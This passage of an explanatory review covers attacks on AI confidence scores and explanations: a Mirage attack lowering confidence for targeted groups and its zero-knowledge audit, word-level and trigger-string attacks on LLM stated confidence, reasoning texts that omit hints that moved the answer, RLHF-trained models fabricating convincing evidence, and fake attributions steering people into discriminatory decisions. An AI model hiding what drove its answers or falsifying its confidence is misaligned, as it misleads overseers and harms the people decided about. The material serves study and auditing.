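|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, seeking a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Census incomes | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| Age from photographs of faces | White men | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 |
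| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 |

Mirage lowered the model's confidence for every targeted group without noticeably reducing its accuracy. A regulator who counted referrals by group might still see that young applicants with poor credit scores went to review unusually often. The lender would reply that such cases are hard to judge, so the regulator needs a way to test whether the uncertainty is real.

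Outsiders can abuse abstention too. Rabanser and colleagues describe work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) in which an attacker poisons the training data so that the system abstains on many inputs and passes them to a human, which makes it slow and expensive to run.

### Checking whether the uncertainty is real

If a model is right about a group 95% of the time but reports 60% confidence, calibration data will show the difference. Confidential Guardian uses this to check for Mirage. The overall calibration error can miss the difference when the group is small. Suppose the group makes up 5% of the data and everyone else's scores are perfectly calibrated. The group then adds only 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.0175 to the overall error, which is less than the error of many models that haven't been manipulated. But if the bin around 0.6 contains nobody else, the gap between accuracy and confidence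 in that bin is 0.35. The check therefore measures each bin separately and fails the model if any gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor sets.

In the loan experiment, the gap in the targeted bin was 0.11, compared with an overall error of 0.03. The gap was 0.33 for faces and 0.58 for willow trees. The loan figure is smaller than the example suggests, since a group that is right 94% of the time at a confidence of 0.6 should show a gap of about 0.34. Presumably other applicants with honest scores near 0.6 shared the bin. If half of a bin is the targeted group and the other half is right 60% of the time, the gap shrinks from 0.35 to 0.175. A provider can therefore shrink the gap by choosing a confidence level that is common among its honest cases.

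Mirage may also be harder to catch than the overall errors suggest. On CIFAR-100, the overall error rose by 0.116, although the attack targeted only 1% of the images. Changing the confidence of 1% of the answers can shift the overall error by at most 0.02, even if each change adds as much error as possible to both the old bin and the new one. The extra training must also have changed the model's confidence in other images, which a more careful provider might avoid.

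A small bias ε pushes the group's scores far below everyone else's, which makes abstention reliable but leaves a clear gap that the auditor can detect. With a larger ε, the group's scores overlap with other people's, so the group is harder for the auditor to spot and for the provider to single out. Rabanser and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well for the attack.

"Confidential" in the name refers to zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a claim about secret data without revealing the data. The provider commits cryptographically to a model. It then proves that the scores for the auditor's reference records came from that model, sorts the records into bins, and proves that the totals in each bin are correct. The auditor learns only whether every bin passed. The provider can't improve the result by inventing scores, and it doesn't have to disclose the model's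 weights.

These proofs are practical for small models. Proofs for the loan model took 0.42 seconds per record, or seven minutes for 1,000 applicants. The researchers estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication for each face photograph, so 1,000 faces would take almost four days.

The cryptography guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but the result also depends on the reference data. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from these data, the gap became steadily harder to see on every dataset. An auditor whose data contain nobody from the group can't detect the attack. The loan group made up 2.2% of the records, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 22 of its members, and an auditor who didn't suspect that group would have no reason to collect more. The protocol can also run on reference data that the provider supplies, which is more efficient.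 But the auditor then has to trust the provider to choose representative records, and the provider has a reason to leave out the targeted group.

Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate further. It doesn't prove fraud, because models also become miscalibrated by accident. A model that passes can still abstain unfairly, since the check covers the scores and not the threshold. For example, a bank with calibrated scores could abstain when confidence is below 0.7 for most people but below 0.9 for one group.

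### Confidence that a language model states

A language model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. The user or developer asks for this in the prompt, for example by requesting an answer followed by a figure from 0% to 100%. Some commercial systems rely on this method because they have no access to the model's internal probabilities. The model generates the figure as text, like the rest of its response, so the figure need not match any probability calculated by a function such as softmax, and its calibration has to be measured separately for each way of asking.

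Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, compared several ways of asking, mainly with two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. The questions came from a medical exam dataset, a set about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and a set that requires several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA). These were the average confidence figures before any attack:

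| What the prompt requested | Llama, misconceptions | Llama, medicine | Llama, multi-step reasoning | GPT-3.5, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer and a percentage | 87.1% | 87.7% | 43.2% | 94.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then both | 86.7% | 89.1% | 92.4% | 96.4% |
| A percentage for each step, then an overall one | 61.0% | 58.1% | 83.6% | 62.5% |

On the reasoning questions, Llama's average confidence more than doubled when the prompt asked it to reason first. On the medical questions, asking for a percentage at each step lowered both models' figures by about 30 points. A provider could therefore raise or lower the displayed confidence by choosing among ordinary prompts, and each choice would be easy to defend. Different prompts can also produce different answers, so part of a change in confidence may be justified. Comparing each set of figures with the model's accuracy under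 the same prompt would show whether it is.

Obadinma and Zhu then tried to lower the stated confidence by rewording questions while keeping their meaning. One attack removes each word in turn to see how far the confidence drops, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms. Another uses the same ranking but also makes small spelling changes. Two simpler attacks make random typos, or randomly replace, swap and delete words, and repeat this until the confidence falls.

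Averaged over the models, datasets and ways of asking, the synonym attack lowered stated confidence on 29% of questions, and the attack that randomly replaced, swapped and deleted words lowered it on 43%. Where either attack worked, confidence fell by about 18 points. Prompts that asked for a percentage at each step were among the easiest to disturb. Under that kind of prompt, the synonym attack lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence on the reasoning questions from 85% to 71%.

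Unlike in the attacks on images, the attacker here doesn't try to keep the answer the same while changing the confidence, and the answer often changed. Under the attack with random word changes, the models changed their answers to 42% of the questions they had first answered correctly and 74% of those they had first got wrong. The fall in confidence may therefore be a reasonable response to a garbled question. The attacks also only lower confidence, so they don't show whether an outsider could make a model report 99% confidence in a wrong answer, which would be more dangerous for a reviewer.

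A further attack, ConfidenceTriggers, searches for one string of words that lowers a model's confidence on many questions. It starts with random strings of words drawn from a list of about 2,000 related to uncertainty. It adds each string to the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's question, and measures how much the average confidence falls. The program keeps the best strings, splices them together and randomly changes some of their words to make new strings to test. The search needs only the model's responses. Once someone has planted the winning string in a shared system prompt, it can affect every later user, including those who ask ordinary questions.

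Across all their methods, Obadinma and Zhu report reductions in average confidence of up to 30%, and they report that most defences were ineffective or made matters worse. They repeated some tests on GPT-4o and the larger Llama-3-70B. All four models are well behind those in use in 2026, so the effects may differ in size on current models. A provider can falsify the confidence display with any model, by instructing it to sound certain or by editing the percentage before the user sees it.

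### What people do with false confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice a false confidence figure. Their 126 participants looked at photographs of cities and picked which of three cities each one showed. Each participant answered first, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but the confidence it displayed averaged 60% for one group of 42, 70% for the second and 80% for the third.

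Few people noticed that the confidence was wrong. Asked whether it was too low, about right or too high, 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI answered correctly, as did 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most participants in both groups thought the confidence matched the AI's ability, and neither group's reported trust in the AI differed significantly from that of the group shown accurate figures. Participants were not told which answers were right, so they could judge the AI only against their own knowledge of cities.

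They followed the figures all the same:

| | Confidence too low (60%) | Accurate (70%) | Confidence too high (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the AI's advice | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

Li and colleagues also measured two kinds of mistake. Misuse, or following wrong advice, rose from 28.2% with accurate confidence figures to 41.3% with inflated ones. Disuse, or rejecting right advice, rose from 73.0% to 83.3% with deflated figures. In a statistical analysis, these changes accounted for the smaller gains in accuracy. Participants still did better with a falsely confident AI than on their own, but both kinds of false figure took away roughly 40% of the benefit they could have had.

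In a second experiment with 126 other people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also showed participants whether each practice answer was right and how well the AI had done overall. A much larger share of people recognized the miscalibration this time, 32 of 42 with the underconfident AI and 31 of 42 with the overconfident one.

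The information didn't lead to significantly better final answers. It reduced misuse of the overconfident AI, but participants also rejected more of its correct advice, and those with the underconfident AI still rejected too much of its advice. Participants rated their trust in the accuracy of the overconfident AI's predictions at 4.4 on average, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the AI was right just as often in both. Someone who knows that a confidence figure is ten points too high can in principle subtract ten, but these participants seem to have taken the false figure as evidence that the answers were worse too. The same information made no significant difference to trust when the confidence was accurate.

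Comparisons between the two experiments are weaker than comparisons within each one, because the researchers ran the experiments one after the other and randomly assigned people only to a type of AI. They also gave the warning and the feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered. A bank that warned its loan officers without telling them how past cases had turned out might see a different effect.

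The errors in the study were also small, with confidence only ten points too high or too low on average. The maximum miscalibration attack, by contrast, made right answers look doubtful and wrong ones look certain. A larger error might do more damage per case or might be easier to notice. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo cite a 2023 study by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which a few confidently wrong answers damaged users' trust and performance, and recovery was very difficult. But people can react to wrong answers only if they find out that they were wrong, and a loan officer who refuses an applicant because of a false 94% confidence score never learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

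## How can a language model's written reasons misrepresent its answer?

A language model generates its written explanation as it generates its answer, adding a word or part of a word at a time to the text so far. LIME and SHAP use a fixed procedure to turn a model's outputs into numbers, which an auditor with the same model, data and settings can recalculate. No such procedure links a written reason to whatever produced the answer, and the model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

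Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model, which recommends refusing the applicant. When asked why, the model might cite her missed payments. If it were told instead that the bank had approved her and asked to explain the approval, it might cite her steady income. It can write either explanation without any record of how it reached its recommendation.

Many systems use chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is asked to give its reasons before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a long reasoning text before a separate visible reply. Reasons that come first can influence the answer, but so can the rest of the prompt, whether or not the reasons mention it.

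### Leaving out what moved the answer

A language model's written reasons can omit something that influenced its answer, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 by planting a bias in the prompt. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed an answer to an authority figure, for example, or gave the answers in the worked examples a positional pattern. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the bias systematically influenced the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention it.

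In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. It identified questions on which a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, then checked whether the reasoning text mentioned the hint. According to Young, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Training that rewarded correct answers modestly increased how often models mentioned hints, but the improvement then levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

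Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that all pointed to wrong answers. Hints in words or tags moved a model to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models were not consistently more open about using hints than smaller ones.

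| What the hint claimed | Reasoning openly relied on the hint (Claude's judgement) | Reasoning acknowledged the hint (keyword search, then other AI judges) |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question marked this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
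| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two columns differ most for the professor. The keyword search counts any mention of him, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on his opinion. Many of the texts therefore seem to have mentioned the professor but attributed the answer to other considerations. A reader would conclude that the model had reached the professor's answer independently.

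DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that the score was higher because the hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed since Anthropic's test. So a percentage from one of these tests is a poor estimate of how often a model will hide an influence elsewhere.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure. Responses from 11 models tested in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials. But this figure includes trials in which the hint didn't change the answer, when there was less reason to mention it. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for and report hints raised the figure to 100%, but they also appeared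 to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. Mehta's detection method searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it may have counted responses that said there was no hint.

A reviewer may see a model's reply but not its reasoning text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the reply in 0.5%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, never mentioned a hint in 819 replies, although 93% of its reasoning texts did.

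These figures probably overstate the contrast. The keywords include common words like "source" and "consistent", which can appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. A short reply to a multiple-choice question may also omit the hint because it gives hardly any reasons. Even so, a reviewer who sees only the reply would miss most of what the reasoning text shows about the hints.

Ordinary details in a loan application can have the same effect as planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) made pairs of applications that differed in one detail and compared a model's decisions on them. They call a detail an unverbalised bias if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the two decisions differ.

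In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Neither response cited religion. The model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but wrote in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 approvals. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The model answered each version only once, so some reversals may have been random. The comparison therefore shows that religion influenced the decisions as a group, but not that it decided any particular case. A loan officer can't make this comparison because she sees only one application and one set of reasons.

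Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger effects in hiring. They told several models not to discriminate, then added realistic details such as the company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasons justified these decisions in neutral terms.

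Karvonen and Marks also changed the models' internal values. They averaged these values over texts about each of two groups and took the difference between the averages as a direction associated with race or gender. They then moved the values for each new résumé to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. This reduced the bias to less than 2.5% in every setting. It also reduced bias when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership in a college's alumni network, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college.

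### Is an incomplete reason a false one?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint tests confuse omission with misrepresentation. A network's calculation is spread over a vast number of internal values, so any short account in words must omit something. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then tested whether those texts had contributed to the answer anyway.

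One test replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. By this standard, more than 20% of the texts that had failed the hint test counted as faithful in many settings, and up to 60% in one.

They also sampled many responses to each question, to see whether a more complete account would eventually appear. Suppose n responses follow the hint and c of them mention it. The chance that a random selection of k responses includes at least one that mentions it is

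faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 16 responses mention the hint, the chance is 12.5% for one response and 77% for eight. For one of the models, the chance with the professor hint rose to nearly 90% with 16 responses. For the other two it stayed below 50%, and with hints hidden in tags or visual markers, extra responses hardly helped.

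These results are a good reason not to call every omission a fabrication, but they are of little help to a reviewer who reads only one response. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it about 90% of the time, but a single response would omit it 87% of the time. Reasoning text can also mislead readers even when it contributes to the answer. For example, a hint may lead the model to write a biased argument, which then produces the answer. Replacing that argument with dots may well change the answer, even though the argument doesn't mention the hint.

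### Training that rewards convincing errors

A model can also learn to give more convincing reasons for wrong answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, preference training led evaluators to accept more wrong answers to reading questions. That training used a reward model built from ratings of similar arguments. Training with a more general reward model, built from users' preferences on a public chatbot comparison site, raised approval of wrong answers by about as much, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

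In a programming version, the evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterward, although they put slightly more effort into checking the later ones. The training reward depended only on the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled the tests people tend to write. One program written after training passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

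On the reading questions, the model fabricated evidence both before and after training. Its fabrications were more convincing after training, and one evaluator cited its made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing. Before training, some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators easily spotted. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

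Wen and colleagues presented all this as a side effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, the word fragments a model reads, although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story. Both the model and its reward were therefore unlikely to track the right answer, which left the model mainly persuasion to learn. For programming, the limit on output length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

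Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup that used the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, that could read whole stories. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, entirely to the missing text. However, when they kept Llama 3.1 and removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but the original pattern didn't return. The change of model, or one of their smaller changes, must therefore also have mattered.

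They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward a model for misleading people. The evaluators in the original study had the full passage, and their mistakes were real. The doubt is about how often a competent developer's training would produce a model that misleads people.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found that training on human feedback increased the share of responses with the highest satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. These results support the mechanism Wen and colleagues proposed more than the size of their effect, because satisfaction with a response is not the same as approval of a wrong answer.

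### Changing the reasons on purpose

Someone who wants a reviewer to accept a model's wrong answer can manipulate the reasons given for it, rather than wait for training to make them convincing. Fan and colleagues describe an attacker who instructs the model to write persuasive reasons, fine-tunes it on misleading ones, or rewrites its explanation before the reviewer sees it. The attacker must leave the answer unchanged and make the explanation suit the context, but can choose its type of argument, apparent evidence, tone and layout.

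In one example, a clinical decision support tool uses a central prompt template to control the style of every explanation, so one change to the template could affect every doctor who uses the tool. An auditor could find a planted instruction by reading the template. Fine-tuning changes the model but leaves no such instruction. Rewriting the explanations after the model generates them changes neither the template nor the model, so an auditor who tested the model directly would see only the original explanations.

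Misleading readers with written reasons takes less work than building the scaffolded models. An attacker who controls the text on the screen only has to supply a plausible paragraph, while fooling LIME requires controlling how a model responds to thousands of synthetic records.

### Reasons a reader can check

Written reasons give a reviewer more to examine than a bare answer does. They may contain a contradiction or a false statement that reveals an error, as the contradictory arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. Reasoning text also often exposes bad behaviour. In Young's tests, models openly acknowledged hints about a stolen answer key at a higher rate than any other kind of hint. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning text can be useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't perfectly reflect the model's internal workings.

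Some reasons let a reader verify the answer without trusting the model's account of how it reached it. A valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it, and anyone can redo a calculation. Lyu and colleagues, whose work Young describes, have the model translate a question into a program or a set of logical rules. The program or rules then produce the answer, so the written steps are faithful by construction. The translation can still be wrong. For example, a program could correctly compute an applicant's debt-to-income ratio but compare it with a limit that the bank never set.

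A source that the reader can open also allows a narrower check. It can expose an invented quotation or statistic, but it helps less when a genuine passage was chosen because it favours the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues found that such passages caused trouble even for evaluators who compared them with the original text. Those evaluators had three minutes to check an argument against a story of about 5,000 tokens, and checkable reasons protect a reviewer only if she has time to check them.

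Many of the decisions that people review cannot be settled by a proof or calculation. A loan officer can confirm every figure a model cites, but she cannot look up whether creditworthiness outweighs a high debt ratio. In Arcuschin and colleagues' example, the model approved one application and rejected another with the same financial details, so checking the figures would not have told her why it treated them differently.

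## Do manipulated explanations make people trust flawed models and wrong answers?

Manipulated explanations have led people in experiments to approve a discriminatory model, believe false headlines and make less fair decisions. The size of the explanations' effect is less certain, because a wrong answer can also persuade people by itself and not every study separates the two effects.

### Approving a biased model

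Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their bail model so that people would object to it if they saw how it worked. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew bail decisions in depth and 31 had at least some familiarity with them. The students marked which of the 37 features in the records a model should use and which it should leave out. They most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender. The researchers' model used race and gender but left out earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and it predicted defendants' behaviour with 83% accuracy.

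In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw one of four sets of if-then rules, assigned at random. One set was the model itself, and the other three were explanations that matched its predictions almost perfectly. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, a decision that an auditor would make rather than a reviewer.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
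|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations differed too little in fidelity to account for these results, and the students' written comments were mainly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, which meant that rules leaving out race did not prove that the model ignored it. The students had as much time as they wanted, so haste does not explain the approvals either.

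The groups were very small. The percentages fit 1 of 11 students, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and probably 8 of 9, which adds up to 40 rather than 41. If the real rules and the most flattering explanation were equally convincing, a gap as wide as the one between them would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. The gap between 70% and 88% is much weaker evidence, because even if those two explanations were equally convincing, the one with the expected features would do at least this much better about a third of the time. Hiding race and gender clearly raised approval, but naming the expected features may have added nothing.

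The students may also have been easier to sway than a real auditor. They had already told the researchers which features they wanted, and the most flattering explanation matched those preferences. The question was also hypothetical, so their answers had no effect on any defendant. A real auditor could ask for more evidence than one set of rules.

Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six students question the model through a program called MUSE. A student could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and get a new set of rules in answer. One of the six said they would trust the model. With so few students, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to 64%. MUSE's answers were also truthful, whereas a provider that controlled such a program could keep race out of its answers.

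### Believing a wrong answer

A reviewer usually has to judge a single answer. Fan and colleagues studied this situation with 205 people from an American university and Amazon's crowdwork site. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions in subjects from medicine to mathematics, each with the AI's answer and a few sentences supporting it. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The explanations came from a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, which was told to persuade people that the given answer was right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and named the main basis for each rating.

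| Basis of the rating | Share of ratings, right answers | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 64.5% | 65.0% | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Own knowledge | 24.6% | 19.9% | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Trust in AI | 10.6% | 14.4% | 3.98 | 4.03 |

In a study by Fan and colleagues, people who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. The researchers conclude that persuasive explanations sustained people's trust in errors. Their data show that these readers missed the errors, but don't show how much trust the persuasive wording added.

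The reason is the comparison they chose. They define a "trust miscalibration gap" for a question q and a way of framing the explanation s:

ΔT(q, s) = (average trust with the adversarial explanation) − (average trust with the benign explanation).

The definition describes a benign explanation as one without the special framing, but in the experiment the benign explanation also always supported the right answer, so the answer and the explanation changed together. If people would have given a wrong answer with a plain explanation a trust rating of 4.5, the persuasive wording would have added almost nothing. If they would have given it 3, the wording would have added about 1.5 points. The measured gap would be −0.06 in both cases.

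Sorting the ratings by their basis also makes the attack look more effective. Someone who spots an error because she knows the subject will probably say she relied on her own knowledge, which removes her low rating from the first row. Across all ratings, trust fell from 4.75 for right answers to 4.38 for wrong ones, both fairly close to the scale's midpoint of 4. Participants never chose an answer themselves, so the study can't show how many wrong answers they would have accepted.

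Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, compared AI verdicts with and without explanations. Their 1,192 American participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise the rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. About half the participants judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. In each group, some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model. For headlines, 289 people saw only the verdicts and 300 also saw explanations.

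| Estimated change in belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when an explanation supported it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

By these estimates, the wrong verdict accounted for about 70% of the damage and the explanation for the rest. Without the group that saw verdicts with no explanations, a reader could easily have attributed all of it to the explanation. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the later conference version, also reports that explanations increased the effect. It describes nearly 600 people judging headlines, which matches the headline half of the original experiment, so it is not a second test.

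The paper's title also claims that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones. Danry and colleagues base this on how far ratings moved. Deceptive explanations moved them 0.40 points further than honest ones for true headlines and 0.29 points further for false ones. They did not preregister this analysis, and the measure favours deceptive explanations. Someone who first rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. If first ratings tended to be right, deceptive explanations would have moved them further even if both kinds were equally convincing.

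At least one trivia item also had the wrong answer. The researchers counted the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, but flight recorders are bright orange, so the supposedly deceptive explanation was right about the color. This error doesn't affect the results for headlines.

### Steering decisions without changing the advice

An attacker who controls only the explanation can still influence people's decisions. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed this by modeling the behavior of people who read the explanations. Their four tasks were to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a passage was biased, and whether a passage was toxic.

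Li and Yin first had 272 people each make 15 decisions with the help of an AI's recommendations and feature attributions. Some attributions came straight from LIME or SHAP, and others had some features randomly removed or exaggerated. They then trained a small neural network, H, to predict a person's decision from the case x, the recommendation y and the attribution e. H predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

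To push people towards a chosen decision t, they searched for a false attribution e′ that would

minimise loss( H(x, y, e′), t ), while keeping the sign of Σ e′ᵢ the same as that of y.

The second condition is meant to keep the attribution consistent with the recommendation, so that a recommendation of "high income" doesn't appear beside reasons for "low income". The search starts from random numbers and never queries the AI model. The attacker therefore needs only a record of how people reacted to earlier explanations and control over what appears on the screen. The resulting attribution reflects how readers behave and contains no information about how the AI model works.

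Li and Yin chose targets that would make people's decisions discriminatory. In the income task, the false attributions pushed people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners. In the reoffending task, they pushed people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. New participants saw either the false attributions, LIME's attributions or SHAP's attributions, and each group had 59 to 92 people. Everyone received recommendations from the same AI model.

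The team measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups. For example, if participants wrongly predicted reoffending for 30% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 20% of the white ones, the gap in false-positive rates would be 10 points. The manipulated attributions widened this gap significantly for income and reoffending, and marginally for toxic text. For biased text, they widened the gap in false-negative rates. Three of the eight comparisons showed clear effects, which is more than chance would usually produce. Li and Yin mainly discuss whether these effects are statistically significant and show their sizes in charts.

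They also conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. Participants rated the attributions on six questions, including transparency, usefulness and trust. The ratings were similar for all three kinds, except that people judging toxic text trusted the AI less with manipulated attributions than with LIME's. But the survey didn't ask whether anything looked wrong, and each person saw only one kind of attribution. People also spent an average of at most about 20 seconds on each decision, since the average session lasted under seven minutes and included five practice decisions.

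The same method can also help people make more accurate decisions. Li and Yin changed the target to the decision most likely to be right, which they estimated by combining people's independent judgements with the AI's recommendations. The manipulated attributions then significantly improved accuracy on three of the four tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a similar case, in which explanations improve decisions without reflecting the model's reasoning. An organisation that tests explanations only by whether its reviewers become more accurate could therefore approve attributions that are made up.

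### False reasons for right answers

A false explanation can do harm even when the AI's advice is correct. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave participants logic puzzles with accurate advice but misleading explanations, and found that the explanations influenced them. They call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI is short for explainable AI).

Incorrect explanations can also harm people's decisions after they stop using the AI. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied 160 people who made decisions with an AI and its explanations. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants identified architectural styles, and incorrect written explanations worsened their performance both with the AI's help and when they later worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. A loan officer who came to believe from false explanations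 that short employment predicts default might keep refusing such applicants after the bank stopped using the AI.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cautions that experiments of this kind measure how accurately people and AI work together, so worse results might reflect a change in trust rather than in understanding. This is a fair objection to the results people achieved with the AI's help, but it applies less to Spitzer and colleagues' later test, because participants took it without the AI.

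### Stated trust and actual decisions

These experiments measured different outcomes, and only some of their comparisons isolate the explanation.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Does the comparison isolate the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Willingness to deploy a model | The same model's real rules | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Stated trust in an answer | A right answer with its own explanation | No, because the answer changes too |
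| Danry and colleagues | Belief in a statement | A verdict without an explanation | Yes |
| Li and Yin | Fairness of people's decisions | LIME or SHAP with advice from the same model | Yes, but nobody worked without an explanation |

Reported trust seems to be the least informative outcome. Li and Yin's participants mostly reported similar trust whichever attributions they saw, although their decisions differed. In the experiment with false confidence figures described earlier, inflated figures led people to adopt more of the AI's advice without significantly changing their reported trust. A bank that surveyed its loan officers about their trust in the system could therefore miss a manipulation that was changing their decisions.

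### What makes a false explanation convincing

Fan and colleagues looked for the most persuasive kind of explanation by combining seven kinds of reasoning, three kinds of evidence, three tones and two layouts into 126 framings. The top-ranked framing combined step-by-step reasoning, citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. With it, people trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones. With the lowest-ranked framing, which used an analogy with equations, they trusted wrong answers 3.51 points less than right ones.

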